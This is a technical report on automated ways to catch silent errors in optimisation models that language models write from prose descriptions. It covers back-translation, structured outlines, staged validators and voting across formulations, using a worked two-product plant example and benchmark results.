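# Automated checks on optimisation models that language models write from prose

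## From a written problem to a solved model, and how it can be wrong without an error

Mathematical optimisation finds the best decision that a set of limits allows, such as how much of each product a factory should make or which nurse should work which shift. Before a computer can solve such a problem, someone has to restate it as a formulation, which consists of decision variables (the numbers to choose), an objective (the quantity to maximise or minimise) and constraints (the limits on the choice). A program called a solver, such as Gurobi or CPLEX, then finds the best solution of the formulation. Solvers are very good at this, but writing the formulation has remained a specialist's job. *OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024) cites a survey in which 81% of Gurobi's commercial users had advanced degrees, about half of those in operations research, the field that studies such problems.

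Large language models now do part of that job. A user describes the problem in prose, the language model writes the formulation and the code, and a solver computes the solution. This works often enough to be useful, but the code can run without an error and return an optimal solution to a different problem from the one the user had. Automated checks aim to catch such a formulation before anyone acts on its solution. Some translate the formulation back into prose or compare it with other formulations of the same text. Others run it on small cases with known answers, change its data, or inspect the solution. The errors they have to catch depend on how a written problem is turned into a solved model.

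### From description to decision

Most later systems follow the pattern that OptiMUS set in 2024, which the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) treats as the canonical architecture. The running example in OptiMUS is a factory that makes several products from raw materials, machine time and labour. The goal is to maximise revenue with the resources available.

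In the first step, extraction, the language model lists the quantities in the text (machine time available, labour per unit, revenue per unit), gives each a symbol, and splits the problem into clauses, one for the objective and one for each constraint. OptiMUS stores the figures separately to keep long tables out of the prompts. The text leaves some constraints unstated, such as that a factory cannot make a negative number of chairs, and the language model has to supply these itself.

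The language model next writes the formulation, clause by clause, and then the solver code, in this case Python that calls Gurobi. The system runs the code. If the code crashes, the system sends the error message back to the language model, which tries again. Otherwise, the code returns a solution, which gives a number for every decision variable and the value of the objective. A person or another program then acts on those numbers.

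Textbook exercises make the extraction look easier than it is, because they state every number in the text. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) moved the numbers into separate tables, added irrelevant columns, and in some versions required the language model to calculate a needed quantity from other columns or forecast it from past values. The best average score was 0.77, on a scale where an exact objective value earns 1 and a close one earns partial credit. The language models tested were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6, so not the newest. Some forecast a value correctly but failed to put it into the formulation, and others copied an old value from the table.

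The person who acts on the solution may be badly placed to check it. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) studies agents that revise optimisation models on request. In one dialogue, the decision-maker agreed to a proposed change and had no way of noticing that the code the agent then wrote left one item, McCoppin, out of an assignment constraint for no good reason.

Two kinds of formulation are enough for this report. In a linear program (LP), the objective and every constraint are linear, meaning that each variable is multiplied by a fixed number and the products are added. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses a firm opens. The decisions that satisfy every constraint make up the feasible region. For an LP with two variables, this region is typically a polygon, and if the polygon is bounded, at least one of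 its corners is an optimal solution. One can therefore solve a small LP by hand by listing the corners and comparing their objective values.

### A plant with two products

Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025), in *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, describe a small engineering plant that is just right for this. In an eight-hour shift the plant makes gearbox housings and mounting brackets. A housing earns a profit of 120 dollars and takes two machine-hours; a bracket earns 90 and takes one. Each item of either kind also needs one hour of inspection. There are ten machine-hours available and, given the length of the shift, eight hours of inspection. With x for the number of housings and y for the number of brackets, the formulation is

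$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & 120x + 90y \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x + y \le 8 \quad \text{(inspection)} \\
& 2x + y \le 10 \quad \text{(machines)} \\
& x, y \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The feasible region has four corners. Making nothing earns 0, five housings earn 600, eight brackets earn 720, and two housings with six brackets earn 780, so the optimum is (2, 6). Both limits are binding constraints there because the plan uses all eight inspection hours and all ten machine-hours. Tightening either limit would rule the plan out.

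A language model reading the same description might write a slightly different optimisation model. The table gives five such versions, what a solver returns for each, and what would happen if the plant followed the plan.

| Version | Plan (x, y) | Objective value | In the actual plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful formulation | (2, 6) | 780 | The best plan |
| Inspection limit omitted | (0, 10) | 900 | Needs 10 inspection hours; there are 8 |
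| Inspection limit reversed, x + y ≥ 8 | (0, 10) | 900 | Needs 10 inspection hours; there are 8 |
| Machine-hours of the two products swapped, x + 2y ≤ 10 | (8, 0) | 960 | Needs 16 machine-hours; there are 10 |
| Invented cap, y ≤ 6 | (2, 6) | 780 | The best plan, at today's profits |
| Objective doubled, 240x + 180y | (2, 6) | 1,560 | The best plan; the real profit is 780 |

All five run, and the solver reports an optimal solution for each. The plant could not carry out the plans from the first three or make the profit they forecast. Omitting the inspection limit and reversing it produce exactly the same output, so nobody could tell from the output alone which fault the model has.

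The invented cap is harder to notice because everything the user sees is correct. The cap excludes valid plans, such as eight brackets and no housings, but this doesn't affect the answer because the best plan has only six brackets. If the profit on a bracket rose above 120, the optimal plan in the faithful formulation would change to eight brackets, while the capped one would still give (2, 6). The doubled objective, by contrast, gives the right plan whatever the data, but its value is wrong by a factor of two. Zadorojniy and colleagues illustrate this with a change of currency, and Li and Hai (2026) prove in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* that multiplying the whole objective by any positive number leaves the optimal decisions unchanged. They count such a formulation as faithful, meaning that it represents the problem described.

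A solver can prove a plan optimal without detecting that the model omits the inspection benches, because it never receives the written description. Its input is a list of coefficients, the direction of each inequality, and the type of each variable. Without the inspection row, the list is shorter but still a valid LP, and the solver correctly proves that (0, 10) is the best solution to that LP. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stock-keeping formulation that ignores spoilage. The solver reports the status "optimal" for plans that contain expired goods.

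Some faults show up when the model is run. If two constraints contradict each other, the solver reports that no solution exists. If both limits were missing from the plant model, profit could grow forever and the solver would report that the problem is unbounded. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues suggest reading that report as a hint that a constraint is missing. *SemOPT* (2026) classes crashes and infeasible models as syntactic errors, which execution exposes. It defines a semantic error as one where the code runs and returns a value but is unfaithful to the description. Other authors use the terms silent failure or hallucination. This report uses silent error to mean a fault in a formulation that runs, returns a solution and raises no error. The first four altered versions of the plant model contain silent errors.

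### The usual faults

Different groups have drawn up their own lists of what goes wrong, and the lists overlap heavily.

- **Wrong sense.** The formulation minimises what it should maximise, or has a sign the wrong way round in the objective. In the plant this gives (0, 0) and a profit of zero, which anyone would notice. In a problem with minimum production targets the result would look much more like a plan.
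- **Missing term.** Part of the objective is absent. If the formulation leaves out the profit on brackets, the plant makes five housings and nothing else.
- **Missing or reversed constraint.** Zadorojniy and colleagues found an inequality pointing the wrong way in a formulation that a language model had written for a standard test problem. *OptArgus* (2026) includes a subtler relative, where an exact rule turns into an "at most" rule. It also has a case where the requirement is present in the formulas and absent from the code.
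- **Swapped data.** A number from the text ends up attached to the wrong product or in the wrong row, like the plant's machine-hours.
- **Invented constraint.** In Liu and colleagues' experiments, language models sometimes derived the missing quantity correctly and then added constraints that nobody had asked for, which cut away part of the feasible region.
- **Wrong variable type.** Another formulation that Zadorojniy and colleagues examined let its variables take any non-negative value when they had to be whole numbers. In the plant this fault would leave no trace, because the best plan comes out whole by itself (whether half a housing counts is one of the things the description leaves open).

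Li and Hai also identify an error in which the language model writes data into the code as fixed numbers. This does no harm until somebody updates the data, after which the formulation still solves the old problem.

Peran and colleagues rank missing or incorrect constraints as the most common of these mistakes, especially constraints that depend on trade knowledge the text leaves out. Wrong variable types come next, then errors in extracting the numbers, and wrong objectives last.

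Strong models still write wrong objectives. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, prints one in full. A telecoms company has to route eight traffic demands through an optical network of nine links, each carrying four wavelengths. Several demands may share a wavelength on a link if they fit within its capacity. The stated objective is to minimise "total wavelength-kilometres consumed", so two demands sharing one wavelength on a 290-kilometre link use 290 wavelength-kilometres between them. GPT-5.6-Sol modelled the routing, wavelengths and capacities correctly, but its objective added up the path lengths demand by demand, which would count that link as 580. The solver returned an optimal value of 3,680, while the reference value is 2,820.

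The figure of 3,680 is exactly the sum of the lengths of the eight demands' shortest listed paths. Sharing between demands does not improve this objective, although sharing was most of the point of the problem. Someone from outside telecoms might well misread "consumed" as the model did, but two other language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5, read it correctly.

### How often running means being right

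Chen and colleagues could spot that error because they had the number 2,820 to compare with. Most research in the field measures success in this way. Execution accuracy is the share of problems on which the computed optimal value equals a reference value, and the reference usually comes from a formulation that somebody has written, checked and solved beforehand. "Equals" allows for rounding. The rule in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* is

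$$|\hat{z} - z^{*}| \le 10^{-4} + 10^{-6}\,|z^{*}|,$$

where ẑ is the computed value and z* the reference. For the plant, anything within about 0.0009 of 780 counts as correct.

The measure is easy to compute and objective, but it misjudges two of the five altered versions of the plant. It accepts the version with the invented cap, which reaches the right value by accident, and rejects the one with the harmless doubling. The references can also be wrong. Peran and colleagues report errors in 15% to 54% of benchmark annotations, which is one reason several groups now use cleaned-up releases.

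The bigger problem is that there is no reference answer in deployment. A plant manager who already had the figure 780 for this shift would not need a language model, because someone would already have formulated and solved the problem correctly. As Li and Hai stress, nearly all reported progress relies on a comparison that is unavailable when someone wants to use the result. Execution accuracy is an average over problems that people have already solved. It gives a rough prior probability that the next formulation is correct, but it can't be used to check that particular formulation.

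Before any checks, the chance that a generated model is correct can be very low. Lian and colleagues built RetailOpt-190, a set of 190 problems in which a shop decides what stock to order and when. A typical problem has three to five products, four to eight periods and ten to thirty constraints that interact. For example, short shelf lives reduce the useful stock, which forces earlier orders, which conflict with delivery times. DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to write the code directly, produced a program with a feasible solution on 173 of the problems (91.1%) but reached the reference value on only one (0.5%). Claude Opus 4.6 produced feasible solutions on fewer problems (72.1%) but reached the reference value on 22.6%.

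"Feasible" here means only that the solver found a solution to the formulation it received, which may still misrepresent the problem. Language models often reverse the order of remaining shelf life, so that fresh stock expires at once. If they leave out the rule that the shop starts with no old stock, the formulation can meet demand with goods that nobody bought, at a cost close to zero.

DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 0.5% is partly due to a strict tolerance, one part in ten thousand for most problems. With a tolerance of 1%, the score rises to 3.7%. The reference formulation also relies on accounting conventions, for instance that the shop pays no holding cost on units that expire the same night, and a formulation that differs on just one of them can miss the reference value. More importantly, the 90-point gap comes from one model on one deliberately hard set, and the same model with the same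 direct prompting scored 60.1% on MAMO-ComplexLP, an older benchmark with shorter problems.

The share of silent failures is much smaller on other problems. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, ran eleven language models on 561 tasks whose wording experts had reviewed. Of the 6,171 programs, 4,602 ended with the status "optimal", and 338 of those (about 7%) had the wrong value. The other 1,569 programs never reached that status, so visible failures outnumbered silent ones by more than four to one. Peran and colleagues' survey, by contrast, puts pure coding errors at only 21% to 31% of failures. The results probably differ because the ratio depends on the problems. Programs tend to fail visibly when the wording is clear and the difficulty lies in size or technique, whereas when many requirements interact, the program runs but omits one of them.

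Newer models have improved greatly on the easy benchmarks. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* includes scores for GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini-4-Argon on cleaned versions of nine public benchmarks. All three exceed 98% on MAMO-EasyLP and 92% on NLP4LP, which is drawn largely from textbooks and lecture notes. They score between 62% and 71% on IndustryOR, which contains problems from industry, and about 60% on Bench4Opt. The institute also had experts assemble a new set of 131 problems, SLAI-OR-Bench, which it kept out of its own training data. On this set, GPT-6.1-Sol scores 45.04% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 44.27%, a difference of one problem, while the institute's own specialised model scores 50.86%. These figures count crashes and unfinished runs as failures along with silent errors, so they do not give the rate of silent errors alone, but they do show that the models of 2025 did not eliminate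 the problem.

*OR-License* (2026) comes closest to a test under working conditions. It uses 31 cases from consulting projects for which clients had paid a total of $3.68 million. The language models received the clients' original materials, which no expert had cleaned up. A hidden evaluation then checked whether the resulting plans were feasible for the client's problem, which is a much stricter test than whether they were feasible for the model's own formulation. The best main configuration of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed 88.39% of the time, so in roughly one attempt in nine the client would have had no plan that met the requirements.

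## Translating the model back into prose

A plant manager has no reference value to check a formulation against, but does have the written description. In back-translation, a program turns the formulation into prose or a structured list of requirements, then looks for differences from that description. A reversed inequality that a reader could easily overlook in a page of solver code is hard to miss when it is written as "inspection must take at least eight hours" and the description says at most eight hours are available.

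First, a language model extracts the requirements from the description, one for the objective and one for each constraint, and writes code for each. A second call to a language model, here called the reader, writes down the requirement that each piece of code implements. A comparer then checks each original requirement against its reconstruction and flags every pair that differs.

### SAC-Opt

*SAC-Opt* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete system around this check. The system first extracts parameters, variables, constraints and an objective. Fixed templates turn the parameters and variables into code, while a language model writes the code for the constraints and the objective. The system translates only the constraints and the objective back into prose.

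Write s for an extracted requirement and ŝ for the reader's version of it. The function δ(s, ŝ) is 1 if the comparer finds that the two mean the same and 0 if it does not. The error set in round t is then

$$
\mathcal{E}^{(t)} = \{\, s_i : \delta(s_i, \hat{s}_i^{(t)}) = 0 \,\}.
$$

The system writes new code for each requirement in this set, leaves the rest alone, and reads the code back again. It repeats this until the set is empty or it has done five rounds. It then runs the program for the first time, and after that it changes the code only if the program fails to run.

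There are two versions of δ. In one, a language model receives the two descriptions of the requirement and outputs yes or no. In the other, a small sentence encoder turns each description into a vector, and the pair passes if the cosine similarity of the vectors is at least 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues tested both on cleaned releases of seven public datasets, using GPT-4o and running each problem five times. They counted an answer as correct if the optimal value and the solution both matched the reference.

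| Dataset | Problems | No correction step | Comparison by language model | Comparison by sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 214 | 82.9% | 86.8% | 83.1% |
| IndustryOR | 42 | 50.5% | 63.8% | 52.9% |
| EasyLP | 545 | 86.6% | 96.5% | 89.8% |
| ComplexLP | 111 | 63.8% | 79.6% | 65.3% |
| NLP4LP | 178 | 90.1% | 94.0% | 89.6% |
| ReSocratic | 403 | 80.2% | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| ComplexOR | 18 | 54.4% | 58.9% | 56.8% |

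The language model scored 6.94 points higher than sentence similarity on average. Compared with no correction, the language model added about 8.5 points on average and sentence similarity about 1.6. On NL4OPT, the similarity version made 4.63 corrections per problem, against 1.13 for the language model. Since about 83% of those problems came out right without correction, the similarity version must have been flagging a lot of correct code.

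These accuracies are for the whole system, so they give neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate, but they are indirect evidence that the language-model comparer works. In the published procedure, the step that rewrites a flagged constraint receives the same requirement as before, so rewriting constraints at random should leave accuracy roughly unchanged. The rise on ComplexLP from 63.8% to 79.6% suggests that the comparer flags wrong code more often than right code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate it against human judgments of single requirements, so the size of this difference is unknown. They do report a correlation of 0.962 between the two comparers' accuracies across the datasets, but this could mostly be because some datasets are easier for both.

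### Reading back the plant

A careful reader who saw only the algebra and the meaning of each variable would describe the five altered versions of the plant roughly as follows.

| Version | What the reader writes | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection limit omitted | Nothing about inspection | A requirement has no counterpart |
| Inspection limit reversed | "Inspection must take at least eight hours" | The description has at most eight |
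| Machine-hours swapped | "A housing takes one machine-hour and a bracket two" | The description has two and one |
| Invented cap | "Make no more than six brackets" | A sentence has no source |
| Objective doubled | "A housing earns 240 dollars and a bracket 180" | The description has 120 and 90 |

Back-translation examines the constraints themselves, so it can find faults whether or not they change the optimum. It distinguishes an omitted constraint from a reversed one, even though both produce the same plan, and it finds the invented cap, which doesn't change today's plan or profit.

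The last row is a false alarm if a rescaled objective counts as faithful, as it does for Li and Hai. A comparer can avoid this false alarm only if it can identify harmless rewrites.

SAC-Opt as published would probably do less well on two of the other rows. Its error set contains only extracted requirements, and the cap on brackets was not one of them, so the cap would come up only if it was in the code for another requirement. Comparing in both directions, from requirements to code and from code to requirements, would fix this. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) makes this two-way comparison clause by clause for assertions about programs. SAC-Opt could also miss the swapped machine-hours, because it loads numbers from a data file. If the two figures are swapped in that file, the constraint's code and the sentence the reader writes from it stay the same.

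### Constraints that the text never states

A list of what the description contains omits anything its writer thought too obvious to mention. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nine reservoirs joined by canals. The task is to find how much water can pass from reservoir 0 to reservoir 8 in a day. The text includes the capacity of each canal, but not the rule that a reservoir along the way can't send out more water than it receives. A language model prompted to reason step by step left out this constraint, and every canal ran full in the optimal solution.

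However, when asked what type of problem it was, the same language model recognised a maximum flow problem, and it included the missing balance constraint when it wrote out the standard formulation for that type. Opt-Verifier bases its check on this. Before formulating the problem, a language model writes an outline with three levels: the general type of problem (maximum flow), the variant (a single commodity), and the individual constraints, both standard and specific to the case. A second call writes the formulation from the description and the outline. A third translates the formulation back into an outline, a fourth compares the two outlines and comments on the differences, and a last call uses those comments to revise the formulation. This is the structure side of Opt-Verifier, which also has a solution side that examines the solver's answer.

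With GPT-4o-mini, the whole system solved 64.3% of the problems in five benchmarks, while direct prompting solved 32.7%. Removing the structure side lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 55.2% on Mamo ComplexLP and from 45.0% to 29.0% on IndustryOR. On ComplexOR, which has only 19 problems, it fell from 78.9% to 68.4%, a difference of two problems.

Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the outline with a plain narrative of the variables, constraints and objective. This scored 54.2% on ComplexLP, about the same as having no structure side, and 34.0% on IndustryOR, a little better than having none. This variant also took the outline away from the step that writes the formulation, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of switching to a narrative. It therefore doesn't establish that ordinary back-translation achieves little or that the recalled problem type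 produces the gain.

They also tested the structure side on errors that language models had actually made. It caught 89% of wrong objectives, 83% of wrong variables and only 67% of wrong constraints, which are the most common kind of fault. They report no figure for wrong parameters. The outline describes relationships but omits the numbers, so the check would miss the plant's swapped machine-hours.

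A recalled problem type is an assumption about what the writer meant, and it can add requirements that the text doesn't state. In one of the paper's examples, a fishery sends its catch by sled dog or truck. The description specifies an LP, which allows fractional trips, but the outline adds that trips should be whole numbers, and the formulation includes this requirement. It makes no difference here because ten truck trips are best either way, but it could with a different budget.

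The structure side also reads the mathematical formulas, not the solver code, so it can't detect errors that a language model introduces when it turns the formulas into code. *ORSMT* (2026) records such a case in IndustryOR problem 71, which is about making boats, planes, trains and trucks from wood and steel. The written model requires at least as many planes as boats, but the code requires at least as many boats as planes. Both have the same optimum, and the code passed the checks in Lian and colleagues' ReLoop. A back-translation of the formulas would not have described the model that was solved, because the solver receives only the code.

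### Direct review, and a human reader

One can also compare a formulation with its source without translating it back into prose. In Fang, Wang and colleagues' *TriVAL* (2026), a language model reviews each stage of the work, with the earlier stages as context, and sends the stage back up to five times if it finds defects.

Checking starts with the specification, which lists the facts in the description, any ambiguities that would change the formulation, and the interpretation chosen for each. A validator checks that the facts are complete and correct, and that nothing in the description contradicts the interpretations. The next validator checks the formulation's variables, constraints and objective. The system corrects local errors, but starts the formulation again if the choice of variables is wrong. The code validator receives the formulation, the code and the result of running it, and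 must determine whether a defect is in the code or the formulation.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, TriVAL solved 89.9% of IndustryOR in its best of five runs, and 78.8% in its best run without any validators. The difference was larger on NL4COP, a set of 150 combinatorial problems that Fang and colleagues wrote for the study, where the scores were 87.3% and 69.3%. Validation raised token use on IndustryOR from 29,200 to 54,900 per problem. It mainly reduced errors in variables and constraints, but most of the remaining errors were also of these two kinds. Of the 20 NL4COP problems that still failed, 12 had a faulty constraint and 6 had a faulty variable.

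A person can also make the comparison. *OptiChat* presents a system that explains optimisation models to the people who have to use them, such as logistics coordinators. A language model reads the solver code and describes every set, parameter, variable and constraint in plain English. A second prompt turns those descriptions into an introduction for someone who knows the business but has never studied optimisation. On 24 models with about a thousand variables on average, this took less than a minute. When experts were asked to describe a model that had a solution, they most often reported needing 18 to 40 minutes.

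Experts also judged the descriptions for accuracy, breadth and clarity and found them comparable with their own, though the paper gives no scores. It doesn't test whether a reader would notice a fault. Experts had written all 24 models, and the system explains the code on the assumption that it is correct. The introduction may also be too smooth to serve as a check. The prompt asks for something coherent and easy to understand, and a writer with that aim will leave out the coefficients first. The list of component descriptions is duller but more useful for checking. The decision-maker who could not see that an agent had dropped McCoppin from an assignment constraint might have noticed a sentence that began "every item except McCoppin".

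### Requirements lost at extraction

If the extraction step misses the inspection limit, the code omits it, the reader writes nothing about it, and the comparer finds that the two lists match. The error goes undetected because the check compares the formulation with the extracted list, and only indirectly with the description.

Zhang and colleagues checked three of their harder datasets by hand and found extraction errors in 8 of 171 problems, or about 5%. Most of the errors involved parameters or variables, which SAC-Opt does not translate back into prose. Constraints and objectives were nearly always extracted correctly. The descriptions in these datasets are also short, averaging between 500 and 660 characters. Those in NL4COP average 3,249, and a client's documents can be far longer.

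Extraction can also add constraints that the description doesn't state. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a cutting-stock problem, in which a mill cuts wide rolls into narrower ones using fixed patterns. The description requires the cut rolls to meet the orders. The extraction step added that every pattern must fit within the width of the roll, and the loop rewrote the code until it included this rule. The rule is sensible, and it does no harm because both patterns given in the data fit. But if extraction had invented a cap on brackets, the loop would have enforced that too.

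A second round trip doesn't solve the problem. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had language models translate 227 rules of Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into English, and into logic again. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once, then tested whether the two logical versions were equivalent. The researchers point out that this test doesn't catch an omission shared by both versions.

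Other errors can also pass this test. In the plant example, the reversed limit x + y ≥ 8 is translated into English as "at least eight hours", then back into x + y ≥ 8. Both translations are accurate, but the error goes undetected because the test never compares the English with the original description. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language-inference model to compare the English versions with the original rules, and it flagged about 16% of the rules that had passed as different in meaning. This figure is rough because that model also makes mistakes on legal text.

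A better remedy is to keep the original text in the comparison. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) requires every extracted requirement to cite the passage it comes from, which makes invented requirements easier to spot. It then checks the formulation against both the requirements and the full description, the code against the formulation, and the data in the code against the data in the problem. The data check should catch swapped figures. Citations could also help find omissions, since a sentence of the description that no requirement cites may contain a requirement that was missed.

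TriVAL's first validator has the same purpose, but the evidence that it helps is modest. Removing it lowered the best score by one percentage point on IndustryOR (one problem) and 1.3 points on NL4COP (two problems). Removing the formulation validator lowered it by 4.0 and 11.3 points. Either extraction loses little on these benchmarks, or a language model rereading the text tends to miss the same things.

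### A reader that already knows the answer

Suppose the reversed constraint in the plant's code is named `inspection_limit` and has the comment "do not exceed available inspection hours". The only sign of the fault is `>=` where there should be `<=`. A reader that relies on names and comments will write that inspection must not exceed the hours available, and the comparer will pass it. Amrollahi and colleagues noticed a mild form of this problem in their back-translations, which tended to repeat the names in the logical vocabulary word for word.

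One can delete the comments and replace the names with neutral symbols. A reader who knows only that x is the number of housings and y the number of brackets has to translate x + y ≥ 8 as "make at least eight items in total", which makes the direction of the inequality plain. But the same reader would translate the correct constraint as "make at most eight items in total", a rule that isn't in the description. Unless the comparer works out that each item takes an hour of inspection, it raises a false alarm. SAC-Opt and Opt-Verifier both keep descriptive names, so their results don't show whether removing them is worthwhile.

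The source description reveals even more than the names. SAC-Opt's reader is instructed to work from the code and not to copy the original requirement. But its prompt includes that requirement, as an example of the structure and length wanted, along with the full problem description, so the reader can see the right answer.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of letting the translating model see the original requirement, though in a neighbouring field. The study used 3,234 formal program specifications and theorem statements, each paired with an English requirement that it either did or did not express. One language model translated the formal text into English without seeing the requirement, and another compared the two English texts without seeing the formal one. When the first model could see the requirement, the share of faulty specifications caught fell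 by 6.0 to 8.8 points, depending on the formal language. Optimisation models may behave differently, but the mechanism is the same, and hiding the original description from the translating model takes no extra work.

In one of their examples, a function was called `remove_front`, but its specification described an array without its last element. The reader followed the specification rather than the name and reported that the function removed the last element.

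It is less clear whether blind translation beats direct review of the kind TriVAL uses. Amster and colleagues compared it with a single model call given both the requirement and the formal text, and supplied both methods with the same list of harmless rewrites. They scored each method by averaging the share of faulty specifications it caught and the share of correct ones it accepted. Translation scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. For statements in the proof language Lean, however, it caught fewer faults than direct review, 88.4% against 95.9%.

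The advantage also depended on the comparer. With Gemini-3.7-flash, the strongest comparer tested, a variant that showed it both the translation and the formal text scored within a point of direct review. The paper also cites another group's earlier comparison on Lean statements, in which direct review did clearly better. A strong model may not need the translation, but a person who can't read solver code still does.

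### Sentences that fit two constraints

Even an honest reader of the model can describe a constraint in a sentence that fits both the right version and a wrong one. "Machine time must not exceed the ten hours available" is true whichever product takes two hours, so it would not reveal that the products' times had been swapped. If someone had entered the inspection limit in minutes, as 480, but left the time per item in hours, as 1, "inspection must fit within the shift" would still sound right.

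A prose translation can also hide a wrong index. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, a formulation applied a warehouse's capacity to the stock left at the end of each month instead of the stock just after purchasing. The sentence "Stock may never exceed capacity" describes both versions. In a warehouse problem that Liu and colleagues discuss, the correct constraint limits shipments to the warehouse's capacity if it is open and to zero if it is closed. Without the link to the opening decision, closed warehouses can ship goods, but the sentence "no warehouse ships more than its capacity" is still true.

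Conditions are hard for language models to translate. Some of the rules that Amrollahi and colleagues could not repair suspended a duty in certain circumstances. The reader restated the exception as a positive rule, and the next translation inverted the meaning. In other rules, a numerical threshold depended on a second quantity, and the dependence was often lost in translation.

SAC-Opt's prompt makes vagueness more likely because it asks the reader to match the length and complexity of the original requirement. If the extracted requirement is a loose summary, the reader has to write another loose summary. A safer prompt would require the figures, units, index ranges and any conditions for every constraint, even if this made the sentences longer and more tedious. The extracted requirement also needs this detail so that the comparer can check the figures against it.

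### Shared misreadings

In the telecoms problem from *SLAI T-Rex-V2*, a careful back-translation of GPT-5.6-Sol's mistaken objective would be "minimise the summed length of all demands' paths". If GPT-5.6-Sol then compared this with the stated goal of minimising "total wavelength-kilometres consumed", it might well see no difference, because it had already understood the phrase that way.

Either of the two language models that read the phrase correctly might have caught the error, which is a reason to use a different language model as reader or comparer. Changing the comparer matters more here, because the reader's sentence was accurate. But this is one example, and models trained on much the same text will share some misreadings.

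Experiments that swap models give limited support to the idea that a different model is better at finding translation errors. When the two logical versions of a rule disagreed, Amrollahi and colleagues asked a language model which translation step had gone wrong. GPT-5.2 nearly always chose the first step when diagnosing its own translations. Replacing it with Claude Opus 4.6 for this one task raised the share of traffic rules that ended in agreement from 82.7% to 90.7%, and of wildlife rules from 78.9% to 94.7%. But Claude also did well when it diagnosed its own work, and most of GPT-5.2's bias went away when the prompt no longer told it to examine the steps in order. The swap seems to have helped because Claude was better at the task under that prompt, rather than because it was a different model.

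Amster and colleagues found that using Gemini-3.7-flash as both reader and comparer, instead of pairing it with a Claude reader, changed their score by at most 1.1 points. But Gemini had not written the specifications, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model checks its own misreading.

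## Comparing several independently generated formulations

A language model that has misread a description may well repeat the mistake when it checks its own work. Another approach is to generate several formulations of the same description from scratch and compare what the solver returns for each. In the telecoms problem, comparing GPT-5.6-Sol's answer with those of the other two language models would have shown that something was wrong.

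A system can compare formulations to choose an answer or to decide whether to trust one. Majority voting chooses the result shared by the largest group of formulations, and it works whenever that result is right. With abstention, the system accepts a result only if enough formulations agree on it, and otherwise passes the problem to a person. This works only if agreed results are right much more often than the rest. The arithmetic below shows that voting can be a good way to choose answers even when agreement is a poor guide to which answers to trust.

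### Grouping the results

*DCP-Bench-Open* (2025), a benchmark of combinatorial problems, uses a simple form of voting. A language model writes several formulations from the same description, and a solver runs each one. The system keeps the first formulation that gave the most frequent solution. If none gives a solution, it keeps the first formulation it received. This doesn't lower the benchmark score, because a blank would also score zero, but in a factory abstaining would be better.

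Other systems group formulations by objective value. *Beyond Verified Answers* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) first puts all objectives in the same direction, so that maximising a profit and minimising its negative are treated as the same. It then groups values that lie within 10⁻⁶ of each other.

Both ways of grouping can separate results that belong together. If the plant earned 120 dollars on both brackets and housings, the plans (2, 6) and (0, 8) would each earn 960, so two faithful formulations could return different plans, and grouping by plan would count this as a disagreement. With the original profits, grouping by value separates the formulation with the doubled objective, at 1,560, from the faithful one, at 780, although both return the same plan.

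Grouping formulations by their answers can also put different formulations together. Omitting the inspection limit and reversing it both give the solution (0, 10) and an objective value of 900. Suppose a language model writes five formulations of the plant problem: two faithful, two with the limit omitted and one with it reversed. The value 900 wins the vote three to two, although neither fault is more common than the correct version. The formulation with the invented cap gives the same answer as the faithful ones, so a group with the right answer can still contain a formulation that will fail when profits change.

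How often a formulation with the right value is still faulty depends on the generator. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write formulations. Their experts examined 30 randomly chosen ones whose values matched the reference and found all 30 correct, though a sample of that size could easily miss a fault rate of a few percent. Li and Hai used a weaker generator, Qwen2.5-7B, and found structural defects in at least 36 of 562 formulations that had the right value.

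A vote can use more than the result. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, also compare the direction of the objective, the number of yes-or-no variables and the number of other whole-number variables. For each formulation, they count how many in the set match it on each of these four features, take the square root of each count and add the roots. They choose the formulation with the highest total.

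The weighted vote can pick a different winner from a plain vote. Suppose ten formulations all maximise and have no yes-or-no variables. Four allow fractions and agree on a value. Six require whole numbers and have the same number of variables, but only three of them agree on a value. A plain vote picks the group of four. In the weighted vote, each member of that group gets √4 + √4 = 4 for its value and variable types, while each of the three that agree gets √3 + √6 ≈ 4.18, so their value wins. Weighting helps if most formulations have the right structure and a few have numerical errors. It wouldn't separate the two inspection faults, which match on all four features.

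### Where the differences come from

The easiest way to get several formulations is to sample one language model repeatedly. At a temperature above zero, the model sometimes picks a less likely next word, so its answers vary. Comparing them can reveal mistakes the model makes only some of the time, such as attaching a number to the wrong product. If the model nearly always misreads a phrase, most of the formulations will contain the same error.

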